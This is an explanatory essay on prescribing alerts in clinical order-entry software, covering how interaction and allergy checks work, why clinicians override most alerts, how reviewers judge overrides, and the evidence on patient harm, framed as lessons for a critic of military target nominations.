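# Alert fatigue and the routine override of prescribing alerts, and what it implies for a critic of military target nominations

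## How prescribing alerts criticise an order

Prescribing alerts are warnings that appear on a clinician's screen when a drug they have just ordered may harm the patient. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts, and in many hospitals they dismiss more than four in five. The reasons are useful to people who design similar software, including software that would object to a proposed military target, because few other checks on expert decisions have decades of logged responses.

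The alerts are part of order-entry systems, the software in which clinicians write orders for drugs, tests and treatments (hospitals often call it CPOE, for computerised provider order entry). *On the alert*, the report of a European workshop, points out that order entry removes the errors that come from bad handwriting and copying even without alerts. Checking adds a database of medical knowledge and algorithms that compare each new order with it.

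### One order from start to finish

Suppose a clinician orders the anti-inflammatory painkiller ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. Ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed and weakens the platelets that help stop bleeding, so the two drugs together are more dangerous than either alone.

A clinician orders ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, choosing the dose and frequency. Before the order goes through, the software finds warfarin in the patient's list of current drugs and looks up the pair in a knowledge base that the hospital has bought. The entry for the pair would hold a severity label, such as "major", and a few lines on the danger and how to manage it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) studied a year of allergy alerts at the University of Alabama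 at Birmingham Hospital, where the knowledge base is a product named Multum.

The hospital's own settings then apply. They may show only the top severity levels, or may have raised or lowered the severity of this drug pair. ONC, the US federal office that certifies health-record software, requires that someone be able to adjust the severity levels for interactions. But ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* restricts this to named users or system administrators, so an ordinary prescriber usually cannot lower the severity of an irritating alert.

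If the pair still clears the threshold, a box appears and ordering stops. The clinician can cancel or change the ibuprofen order, or continue with it, often after choosing a reason from a menu. The Birmingham menu for allergy alerts includes "Interaction noted, will take precautions" and "Order already exists". The software then logs the alert, the response and the reason. Most research on overrides starts from these logs, but the recorded reasons deserve less trust than the counts. Physicians at Birmingham told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate the alert and pick something meaningless, such as the default option.

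An *override* is going ahead with the order unchanged after an alert appears, and *acceptance* is cancelling or changing the order. An *interruptive* alert halts work until the user responds, while a *passive* alert only appears on the screen. A *soft stop* is an interruptive alert that the user can dismiss alone, sometimes only after giving a reason. A *hard stop* requires somebody else to release the order. Hospitals also build alerts that fall between the two. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes one at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where physicians had to enter a password to override a drug interaction alert.

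A doctor may override an alert and still act on its warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that the most common reason for overriding an interaction alert at a Saudi hospital was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose (27.1%). A doctor who orders both drugs and then books extra blood tests has arguably responded as the alert intended, but the log still counts the response as an override.

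The lookup uses little more than two drug names. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) describes existing interaction checks as often simplistic and as ignoring the patient's circumstances. If the clinician has already considered bleeding and wants ibuprofen for only two days, along with a drug that protects the stomach, the same alert is likely to appear with the same wording. The software may also have no way to find out what the clinician intended, because the federal rule on order entry, which FindLaw reproduces, makes a field for the order's reason optional. ONC also expects the checks to run only on structured data, meaning coded entries and not typed notes. The checks therefore need not catch warfarin that appears only in a colleague's free-text letter, and they can still raise an alert for warfarin the patient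 stopped last month if nobody has removed it from the list.

### The kinds of check

Like interaction checks, the other prescribing checks compare an order with a stored table, but they use different parts of the patient's record.

| Check | What triggers the alert | Data the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-drug interaction | Two drugs that may harm in combination | The new order, the list of current drugs, a table of pairs with severity labels |
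| Allergy | A drug that matches or resembles a recorded allergen | The patient's allergy list, a grouping of drugs into classes |
| Duplicate | The same drug, or a close relative, already on order | Current and recent prescriptions, including other clinics' |
| Dose | A dose outside the usual range | Dose and frequency, often weight and age, a table of ranges |
| Kidney function | A drug or dose that is unsafe when the kidneys work poorly | A recent blood test of kidney function |
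| Age | A drug that is risky for the old or the very young | Date of birth, a list of such drugs |
| Formulary | A drug missing from the hospital's or insurer's approved list | That list, and sometimes the patient's insurance plan |

How well a check works depends heavily on that last column. For example, Yang, Lo and colleagues (2018), in *A Clinical Decision Support Engine Based on a National Medication Repository*, point out that order entry cannot rule out duplicate prescriptions unless facilities share a patient's drug history, so they built their own check on Taiwan's national repository. The kidney check is only as reliable as the patient's last test. It belongs to a wider group that *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review, calls drug-laboratory alerts, which cover drugs that require close monitoring of the patient's body before and after they are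 taken.

Allergy checks show how a reasonable matching rule produces a great many alerts. The Birmingham system fires when the drug exactly matches the recorded allergen, when the two belong to the same class (codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy), and when they share only a broader allergen group. Of the 101,492 allergy alerts that the hospital's prescribers received in 2023, only 9.7% were exact matches. The allergy list also includes other adverse reactions, which ONC, for certification, counts as grounds for an allergy alert. At Birmingham, nausea, which is usually a side effect, made up 16.3% of the reactions behind overridden alerts.

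Unlike other prescribing alerts, formulary alerts mostly concern cost and supply, but to the clinician they are still one more message about the order.

### Critics and recommenders

All of these checks are critics, because the software objects if it finds a problem with a decision the clinician has already formed. A recommending system proposes the decision. This distinction comes from early work on medical expert systems. Van der Lei (1991), in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records*, describes a consultation model, in which the program takes in facts about the patient, asks questions and produces advice. In the critiquing model, the physician also submits the decisions he or she intends to make, and the program agrees or suggests alternatives.

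Perry Miller's ATTENDING, from the early 1980s, is the classic critic. An anaesthetist gave it a plan for managing a patient under anaesthesia, and the program discussed the plan's risks and the trade-offs between them. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) reports that anaesthesia trainees were using it experimentally. Miller objected that programs that simulate a physician's decision-making end up "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine", and he expected social, medical and medicolegal advantages from starting with the physician's own plan. The journal article on the system, *ATTENDING*, suggested that the approach "may prove more acceptable clinically".

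Today's override rates make that hope look optimistic, but the comparison is not quite fair to Miller. ATTENDING examined a whole plan that its user had submitted for comment, whereas a drug alert responds to a pair of drug names while the user is trying to finish an order. Van der Lei's own program, HyperCritic, was somewhat closer to modern alerts. It commented on general practitioners' treatment of high blood pressure using only the electronic record, without questioning the doctor. Yet van der Lei held that the central task of a critique is to work out what the treating physician intended and then judge the actions against that aim. An ordinary interaction check does not work out the physician's intention, which is probably a large part of why its objections can seem irrelevant.

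The stored rules have a separate origin in a trial that McDonald (1976) ran in an outpatient clinic and reported in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*. A computer compared patients' records with protocols written in advance, many of them about conditions that drugs treat or cause, and suggested on paper that the physician check a symptom, order a test or change a treatment. *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, a later commentary, reports that the suggestions appeared in a "Surveillance Report" and on the form for the visit, and that one group of residents received them for about two months while another served as controls, after which the groups swapped. Physicians acted on 51% of 327 events when they had the suggestions and on 22% of 385 when they did not. Physicians' years of training made no significant difference. McDonald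 concluded that many of the errors came from "man's limitations as a data processor" rather than from faults that teaching could correct.

These were reminders rather than criticism, because the printed suggestions reached the physician before any decision. Later alerts adopted the method of running fixed rules over a patient's record. The result is usually described as a success, and it was, but physicians still did not act on about half of the suggestions, even though these came on paper and did not block their work. *Use of a Computer to Detect and Respond to Clinical Events* (McDonald, 1976) reports a similar pattern in a sister trial in a diabetes clinic, where clinicians responded to 36% of the suggestions to repeat an overdue test. So a fair amount of non-response predates pop-up alerts. The percentages do not distinguish suggestions that physicians sensibly set aside from ones they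 missed.

Some alerts straddle the line. Imagine that the warfarin box also offers paracetamol, with a button that swaps it for the ibuprofen. Van der Lei would still call this a critic, since his definition allows for alternatives, but it seems clearer to treat the box as holding two messages, an objection to one drug and a recommendation of another. The clinician can agree with the objection and reject the recommendation, and a log with only "accepted" and "overridden" in it will lose the difference. The offer also changes the cost of agreeing. A bare objection leaves the clinician with a patient in pain and no plan, and overriding is then the quickest way to finish; the button removes that work, at the price of some clinicians taking the substitute without much thought. (In targeting the same feature would be far more serious, because a critic that offered a substitute target would be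 nominating something to attack.)

### Why there are so many alerts

Most hospitals take their alerts from lists that someone else compiled. A company that sells one knowledge base to many kinds of hospital has a reason to make it complete, since an interaction that hardly matters on one ward may matter on another. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Interaction Information* describes deciding what to include as seldom straightforward, and notes that the producers also face potential liability.

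*Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) attributes the excess of alerts mainly to vendors' concern about liability. According to the paper, vendors' lawyers were warning that a missing interaction could lead to a lawsuit, and vendors responded with "massively over-inclusive" warnings. Some vendors also wrote contracts that barred hospitals from changing the severity levels. The lawyers' advice is understandable from the vendor's side, because an omission might cost the company a great deal, while a useless alert burdens whoever has to click through it.

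The legal danger was largely hypothetical, and fear of lawsuits seems to have shaped the lists much more than actual lawsuits did. When Ridgely and Greenberg searched a national database of jury verdicts, they got 22 hits, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over drug interactions. A second database gave four hits and no such cases. No court at that point had applied product liability standards to computer software. Ridgely and Greenberg also suggest that the lawyers might be wrong and that too many warnings could increase the legal risk, since a plaintiff could argue that the excess makes the warnings useless and is therefore a design defect.

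Prescribing software gives physicians more warnings than they can attend to, and it also keeps an audit trail of the warnings they ignore. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22" and think it could put physicians off the technology altogether.

The US government then made the checks hard to refuse by paying hospitals and clinicians, under the HITECH Act of 2009, for "meaningful use" of certified electronic records. To qualify, a clinician had to attest that interaction and allergy checks had been on for the entire reporting period. *Drug Interaction Checks* (2014), from CMS, the agency that ran the payments, allowed no exclusions. Hospitals also had to add a decision-support rule, and CMS's *Clinical Decision Support Rule* (2013) did not let them count these alerts towards it. By the time of CMS's *Clinical Decision Support* (2016), clinicians needed five other interventions as well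 as the checks. Only formulary checks began as optional, and CMS's *Drug Formulary Checks* (2013) lists them as a menu item that clinicians could choose.

The incentive rules measured only whether interaction checks were switched on. A clinic was paid no more for a shorter list and no less if its doctors dismissed every alert. But the rules only partly explain the volume of alerts. ONC sets no standard for the checks, so a hospital could in principle have complied with a short list of serious interactions, and ONC was itself paying for a project to draw one up. The rules kept the checks running, while the vendors' lists determined how often they fired. Most of the decision support that had proved useful, Ridgely and Greenberg note, was "homegrown" at large institutions that had invested heavily in their own knowledge bases, whereas the incentives spread commercial products to everyone else.

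ONC has since reduced its certification requirements, but it has apparently left the requirement for interaction and allergy checks unchanged. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule of October 2026 cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* did not list the interaction and allergy checks among the removals and revisions, and the contents of the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), list no change to them.

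## How often alerts are overridden, and how often rightly

The share of prescribing alerts that clinicians override appears to have changed little in twenty years. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a 2006 review of 17 papers, put the rate between 49% and 96%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-drug interaction alerts and found rates from 55.4% to 95.7%, with a pooled estimate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The two reviews are not strictly comparable, because the older one covers drug safety alerts in general.

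*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) has the largest count, covering all the interaction alerts that ten US sites showed in 2016. Clinicians overrode 2.8 million of 3.1 million, or 91%. This pooled rate is a reasonable single figure, but rates at individual sites ranged from 65% to 95%. One site produced 46% of the alerts, and weighting all sites equally lowers the average to about 87%.

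Some groups of clinicians override less. In a large outpatient study, clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts of all kinds (52.6%), and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they sampled to be right. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital instead of relying on logs. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts, though being watched may have made them more careful, and the sample is small. By contrast, Masud and colleagues found that prescribers in Birmingham overrode 98.9% of their allergy alerts in 2023.

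### An alert that clinicians mostly accepted

A high override rate is not inevitable. Sanford Health, a US health system, uses an interruptive alert for patients whose genetic test shows that they break down certain painkillers slowly. The drug can build up in these patients and cause side effects such as stomach bleeding. Massmann, Petry and colleagues examined 2,361 of these alerts for 978 patients in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025). Clinicians overrode 882 of the alerts, or 37%.

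Unlike an ordinary interaction alert, this one depends on a test result from the patient, which probably makes clinicians more likely to accept it. But the design also makes it easy to accept, because the default response removes the painkiller and the alert offers naproxen, a similar drug that suits these patients better. A clinician who clicked through without reading would tend to accept the alert, so the 37% doesn't measure only how persuasive it was.

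The patient's history mattered more than anything else Massmann and colleagues measured. Clinicians accepted 96.1% of the alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for these painkillers. They accepted only 25.1% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old, a cut-off the researchers took from the data. The override rate for these recent users was therefore about 75%, close to the pooled rate for interaction alerts. This makes sense, because a patient who has taken the drug for months without trouble gives the clinician some evidence that it is safe. Clinicians may also have seen the same alert for the same patient before and grown tired of it.

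Accepting the alert did not always clearly benefit the patient either. In 43% of responses, the clinician removed the painkiller and ordered nothing in its place. In nearly 15%, the clinician ordered another type of painkiller, such as an opioid, which has its own risks. Massmann and colleagues suspect that many of these patients would have received the opioid anyway, because it often came in a preset bundle of orders.

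### What the counts leave out

Most override rates count every appearance of an alert separately, even if a clinician settled the question long ago. At Birmingham, patients with allergy alerts had an average of 11.1 each over the year, and 70% of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received. The Sanford alert could fire when the clinician entered an order and again when they signed it.

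Repeat alerts tend to raise the override rate, because cancelling a drug usually ends the alerts about it, while keeping the drug allows them to return. Suppose ten patients each trigger one alert, and clinicians cancel the order for nine of them. The tenth patient needs the drug, so the clinician overrides the alert, then renews the order ten times and overrides the alert each time. The log holds 20 alerts, 11 of them overridden, so the override rate is 55% even though the clinicians followed the alert for nine of the ten patients.

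Re-ordering can make a log undercount overrides. A clinician may cancel an order when the alert appears and enter it again later, which a simple log can record as an acceptance. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, looked for this in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where the alerts are passive. They counted an alert as overridden if the physician gave the same patient an identical prescription within 48 hours. The log had classed 200 of the 382 alerts in their sample as overrides and 182 as changed orders. After reading the patients' records, they counted 355 overrides (92.9%), so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were really overrides.

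An earlier study by the same team, using only the log, found a rate of 61.9%. Re-ordering accounts for only part of the gap between the two studies, because the hospital had changed its knowledge base in the meantime and the new sample covered 20 alerts that physicians often override. Even so, the 155 re-orders are a good reason to distrust acceptance rates from studies that did not check for them.

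Overrides are hardest to classify when a clinician keeps the order but follows the advice in another way. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, where clinicians overrode 60.2% of 24,849 alerts. The software only let clinicians cancel the order or override the alert, so those who meant to lower the dose, as the alert recommended, had to override it. Clinicians gave this reason for 84 of the 496 overrides in the study's sample. At Sanford a lower dose counted as acceptance, so the same behaviour would raise the override rate in one study and lower it in the other.

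Wright and colleagues also found 11,969 overrides in which the clinician effectively agreed with the alert, for example by saying they would order the new drug and stop the other one. This removed the dangerous combination if the clinician followed through.

Passive alerts often leave no click to count, so researchers have to infer doctors' responses from the prescriptions. In *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*, Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues (2024) checked every 24 hours whether each alert at Heidelberg University Hospital was still on display. 80.9% of the interaction alerts disappeared while the prescription continued. Counting these as accepted would imply an override rate of about 19%, compared with the pooled rate of 79.8%. Bittmann and colleagues warn against this reading because doctors change prescriptions for many reasons, the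 software did not record whether anyone had looked at an alert, and there was no control group.

Differences in how hospitals count repeats, re-orders and dose changes can easily move an override rate by tens of percentage points, so comparing two hospitals' rates is of little use unless both count these in the same way.

### How reviewers judge an override

An *appropriate override* is one that expert reviewers, usually pharmacists and physicians, judge to have been right for that patient. The reviewers agree on criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and published evidence, and then read the charts of a sample of patients. Often two reviewers judge some of the same cases, and the study reports their agreement as a kappa score, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

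Slight and colleagues give an unusually full account of their criteria. First, a physician and a pharmacist screened the drug pairs. They classed certain combinations as inappropriate, such as pairs that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, and this removed 158 of the 496 overrides. The remaining 338 (68.2%) counted as appropriate. A reviewer then checked the charts of these patients to see whether the clinician's stated reason held up:

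- If the clinician had promised to monitor the patient, the relevant test had to be ordered within a time limit. The limit was three days for methotrexate, three weeks for the clotting test used with warfarin, and 12 weeks for lithium.
- If the clinician wrote that the patient already tolerated the combination, five half-lives of the newer drug had to have passed. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug.
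- If the clinician saw no reasonable alternative, the evidence had to show that no drug of the same class was safer, or the clinician had to have monitored the patient or adjusted the dose.

The screening step was strict because it was based more on the pair of drugs than on the patient. Overriding an alert for a listed combination counted as wrong even if the clinician had weighed the risk and watched the patient closely. The study was lenient about follow-through. Clinicians carried out the intended action in only 214 of the 338 "appropriate" cases. If an override is right only when the clinician follows through, the appropriate share falls from 68.2% to 43%. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so neither percentage describes the typical clinician at these practices.

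*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a systematic review of 23 studies, found that reviewers judged anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The two ends of that range come from very different alerts. The 29.4% is from a study of kidney alerts alone. The 100% is from outpatient overrides of allergy alerts for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, where the clinicians' reasons included that the patient did not have the recorded allergy. The individual studies in the review give these ranges:

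| Type of alert | Lowest share of overrides judged appropriate | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 83% | 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% |
| Formulary | 57% | 82.8% |
| Dose | 43.9% | 88.8% |
| Age | 14.3% | 57% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 87.5% |
| Drug-drug interaction | 0% | 84% |

(The review's abstract gives 63.4% as the low end for allergy alerts, but in its table that number is an override rate, from a study with no appropriateness result.)

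Clinicians seem to be nearly always right when they override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, also found this in nearly 340,000 overrides at one institution, but most overrides of kidney and age alerts there were inappropriate. One likely explanation is that a kidney alert uses the patient's own blood test, while an allergy alert may rest on an old note about nausea or a loose similarity between two drugs.

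The share of overrides judged appropriate also varies widely between studies of the same type of alert. In two intensive-care studies by Wong and colleagues, both included in the review, 27% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate in the first and 87.5% in the second. For age alerts, the share was 57% in the first and 14.3% in the second. The 0% for interaction alerts comes from a study of overrides that clinicians had justified as "inaccurate warning", which is not a typical sample. O'Sullivan and colleagues looked only at interaction alerts and still found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. They attribute part of the difficulty of comparing studies to the lack of standard measures.

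Reviewers within a study usually agree, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97 in the 2020 review. High agreement means that two reviewers applied the same criteria in the same way, but those criteria could still be far too strict or too lenient. Agreement was much lower in Seoul, where the passive alerts collected no reasons and reviewers had to judge both the alert and the response from the record. Kappa there was 0.47 for whether the alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the physician had responded well.

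### Why "will monitor" reveals little

The reasons clinicians select from a menu when they override an alert are a poor guide to whether the override was sensible, because the menus are inconsistent and often include irrelevant options. Wright and colleagues counted 177 different reasons across their ten sites, with as few as three at one site and 100 at another. Seven sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", often because a single list served every type of alert. Clinicians chose these irrelevant reasons 84,911 times.

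The most common category of reason was "will monitor or take precautions", which made up about 40% of the overrides with a stated reason. Only five of the ten sites offered such a reason. One of the two sites that made a reason compulsory supplied two-thirds of all the stated reasons, so the national ranking depends heavily on that site's menu of reasons.

Slight and colleagues found 121 appropriate overrides in which the clinician had promised to monitor as recommended, but the chart showed the monitoring in only 43 of them (35.5%). Most of the monitoring did not take place even though the software in these practices let clinicians order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert. The extra work of ordering tests separately therefore does not readily explain the gap. It may still be a barrier elsewhere, since Wright and colleagues found only one site where clinicians could order precautions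 directly from an alert, and only for a few interactions.

A doctor who gives "Will monitor" as the reason for an override may have read the alert and ordered the test, meant to order it and forgotten, or picked the first item on the list without reading anything. The log entry is the same in each case. At Birmingham, the most common reason for overriding an allergy alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%), although these alerts were for allergies, not interactions. Another 29.1% of the overrides had the reason "Chart Review: No action", which Wright and colleagues class among the reasons given by people who were not ordering a drug. If those users chose it truthfully, more than a quarter of the Birmingham overrides were not prescribing decisions.

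A missing reason is weak evidence of carelessness. In 80 of the overrides that Slight and colleagues reviewed, the clinician chose "Other" and typed no explanation, but the patient's notes contained a possible reason in 70 of them. This does not show that these clinicians were more careful than those who wrote "will monitor", because a possible reason is easier to find in the notes than a blood test ordered on time. Still, a hospital that accepted "will monitor" and faulted blanks would probably misjudge many of its doctors.

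### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Suppose two hospitals run the same software and each gets 100 alerts, 10 of which point to a real problem that calls for changing the order. Clinicians at each hospital change 10 orders and override 90 alerts.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem, clinician changes the order | 10 | 0 |
| Real problem, clinician keeps the order | 0 | 10 |
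| No real problem, clinician changes the order | 0 | 10 |
| No real problem, clinician keeps the order | 90 | 80 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

The override rate is the same at both hospitals, even though Hospital A uses the alerts perfectly and Hospital B would be safer with the software switched off. Hospital B's clinicians miss every real problem and also change 10 orders that were fine.

The share of overrides that were appropriate is only slightly more informative. It is 100% at hospital A and 89% (80 of 90) at hospital B, and most managers would be happy with 89%. The useful number is the share of real problems that clinicians acted on, which is 10 out of 10 at hospital A and 0 out of 10 at hospital B. To calculate it, reviewers have to judge the alerts as well as the responses, and include the alerts that clinicians accepted, but many studies review only a sample of overrides.

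Park and colleagues, adapting a framework by Allison McCoy and colleagues, classified alerts by whether they were relevant to the patient and whether physicians heeded them. Only 28 of the 382 alerts were relevant. Physicians heeded 13 of those and wrongly ignored 15. They also rightly ignored 340 irrelevant alerts, so 96% of the overrides were appropriate. Across the whole sample, the reviewers approved of 92.4% of the physicians' responses. A physician who ignored every alert without reading it would have scored 92.7%, because 354 of the alerts were irrelevant. The score was high because the alerts were poor, and it is hard to tell from it that physicians missed more than half of the relevant ones.

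The first response in the Seoul log was also a poor guide to whether an alert was relevant to the patient. Of the alerts classed as overrides, 7% were relevant, compared with 7.7% of those classed as changed orders. These figures are rough because they rest on 28 relevant alerts and weak agreement between reviewers, but they don't support the idea that physicians were picking out the alerts that mattered.

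Compare this with Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, who evaluated more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them, a rate close to the one in Seoul, but chart review found only 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. That works out at about 52 wrong overrides per 100 alerts, against about four in Seoul. The comparison is not a clean one, because Park and colleagues left interaction alerts out and the two teams used different criteria. Still, the gap is more than tenfold, and nobody could have guessed it from the override rates. (How often a wrong override goes on to harm the patient is a separate question.)

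An override rate puts an upper limit on how much an alert can achieve directly. Birmingham's prescribers accepted only 1,074 of the year's allergy alerts, so if those alerts prevented harm by stopping orders, they did so in at most about 1% of cases. The rate is also a fair measure of how often the software interrupts people without changing the order. A rate near 100% for a single rule is a good reason to examine the rule, but not by itself a reason to delete it. The Seoul physicians overrode irrelevant and important alerts alike, so a hospital that deleted rules purely by override rate could delete some that its doctors ought to follow.

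Differences in override rates within one hospital are probably more informative than its overall rate. If prescribers were weighing each alert, they should override warnings about life-threatening reactions less often than warnings about mild ones. At Birmingham they overrode 98.5% of the former and 98.9% of the latter. The similarity could reflect habit, or overriding may have been right in both groups, since many of those patients had already taken the drug safely. At Sanford the rate was about 4% for patients new to the painkillers and about 75% for recent users. This suggests that clinicians there were at least taking the patient's history into account, which would not have been apparent from the overall rate of 37%.

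## Whether overridden alerts lead to harm and heeded ones prevent it

There are three separate claims to assess: that alerts change what clinicians prescribe, that alerts prevent harm to patients, and that overriding alerts causes harm. A wrong override often harms nobody, and an alert could change thousands of prescriptions without making any patient safer.

Researchers have often tested how alerts affect prescribing, but they have rarely followed patients for long enough to test the claims about harm. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes, and only five of the 23 override studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* looked for adverse drug events, which are harms caused by a drug.

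### What happens to patients after an override

Some studies measured whether overrides put patients at risk, but not whether patients were injured. Slight and colleagues, for example, found that 28.5% of the inappropriate overrides in their sample put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. The five studies that did look for injuries all found more after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones.

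Three of the five studies come from one research group's work in intensive care. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*, found seven adverse drug events in a random sample drawn from more than 47,000 overridden alerts. They reviewed only the sample, so dividing seven by 47,000 would badly understate the risk. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied alerts about high doses.

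The group's other study, also included in the 2020 review, examined 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those judgments, decided whether the drug had harmed the patient. They found 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, six times the rate of 2.74 per 100 for appropriate ones.

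The absolute numbers are less alarming. The study found 56 events, and the patient's illness or something else could have caused 52 of them. Of the 50 serious events, 36 were prolongations of the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram (ECG). A very long QT interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. The only life-threatening event was a cardiac arrest in a patient whose QT interval was already very long on admission, and the override was only possibly related to it.

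The published rates presumably cover only the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug, because 56 events in all 2,448 overrides would be 2.3 per 100, which is lower than the rate in either group. If so, most of the harm would have followed overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate (roughly 43 events, compared with 13 after inappropriate ones), because there were many more of them.

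Some of the sixfold difference probably comes from the patients rather than the overrides. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and an organ failure score. But the criteria for an appropriate override included the patient's QT interval before the drug, and a QT interval above 500 milliseconds afterwards counted as harm. A patient who started at 490 was therefore more likely both to have the override judged inappropriate and to be counted as harmed, even if the drug lengthened the interval very little.

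Edrees and colleagues found a smaller difference for high-priority interaction alerts. When the patient received the drug, reviewers found an adverse event in the chart after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, heeding the alert would have prevented about five adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides.

A few studies found almost no harm, but they were small or had other safeguards in place. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overridden alerts for "contraindicated" drug pairs. Even if one such override in 15 caused harm, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no harm in 43 overrides.

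*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where pharmacists reviewed overrides of very severe interaction alerts. They made recommendations in 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of these. In a hospital like this, a pharmacist may still catch an error that gets past the alert before it reaches the patient.

### Comparing clinicians who heeded the same alert with those who did not

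Comparing inappropriate overrides with appropriate ones cannot show what would have happened if the clinician had heeded the alert. That requires patients who triggered the same alert but whose clinicians responded differently. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Trinkley, Simon and Rosenberg, 2025) studied such patients. The alert, used at the US health system UCHealth, fires when a clinician orders one of ten drugs that lengthen the QT interval for a patient with a previous QT interval of at least 500 milliseconds.

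The alert fired in 14,963 of 178,097 hospital stays, and clinicians removed the order about 60% of the time. It identified patients at higher risk, 16.7% of whom went on to have a prolonged QT interval, compared with 8.5% of the others. But the clinician's response made no detectable difference to that risk or to the risk of death. The risk of a prolonged QT interval was also no lower after the hospitals introduced the alert than before.

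This is the most direct evidence against the alert, but it is not strong. Only 2.8% of the stays came from before the alert, and in the same comparison the odds of dying in hospital were 43% higher after it was introduced. Trinkley and colleagues doubt that the alert caused this increase and suspect unmeasured differences between patients. If such differences can explain the increase, they could also hide a benefit from the alert.

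Sicker patients also trigger more alerts. In the group with the highest death rate, the alert fired in 14.5% of stays, compared with 8.4% overall. Clinicians may then order more ECGs for these patients and so find more long QT intervals. Clinicians' choices to heed or ignore the alert also depend on how ill the patient is and on what else they could prescribe, so although an earlier study by the same team found fewer deaths among patients whose clinicians ignored the alert, this doesn't show that ignoring it is safer.

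### Whether alerts change prescribing

The evidence on prescribing is better, though weaker than the overall count suggests. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 (84%) reported an improvement. Among the before-and-after studies, 89% reported one, but only eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%) did. Hospitals that install alerts often change other things at the same time, which could account for some of the difference. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies allowed for seasonal changes.

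Interaction alerts did worse than most other types, improving prescribing in five of 10 studies. Drug-laboratory alerts improved it in nine of 11, dose-range checks in six of seven, and allergy alerts in all four. Allergy alerts can improve prescribing even though clinicians often override them. An alert that clinicians override 95% of the time can still change one order in 20, and a large enough study will detect that.

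An earlier review was less favourable, but how much less is unclear. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of interruptive medication prescribing alerts* (Page, Baysari and Westbrook, 2017) covered 23 hospital studies. According to a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, 17 of the 23 found a significant benefit, which would be 74%. The 2025 review gives the figure as 53%. Seventeen is 53% of 32, so the 23 studies may have tested 32 alerts between them, 17 of which showed a benefit.

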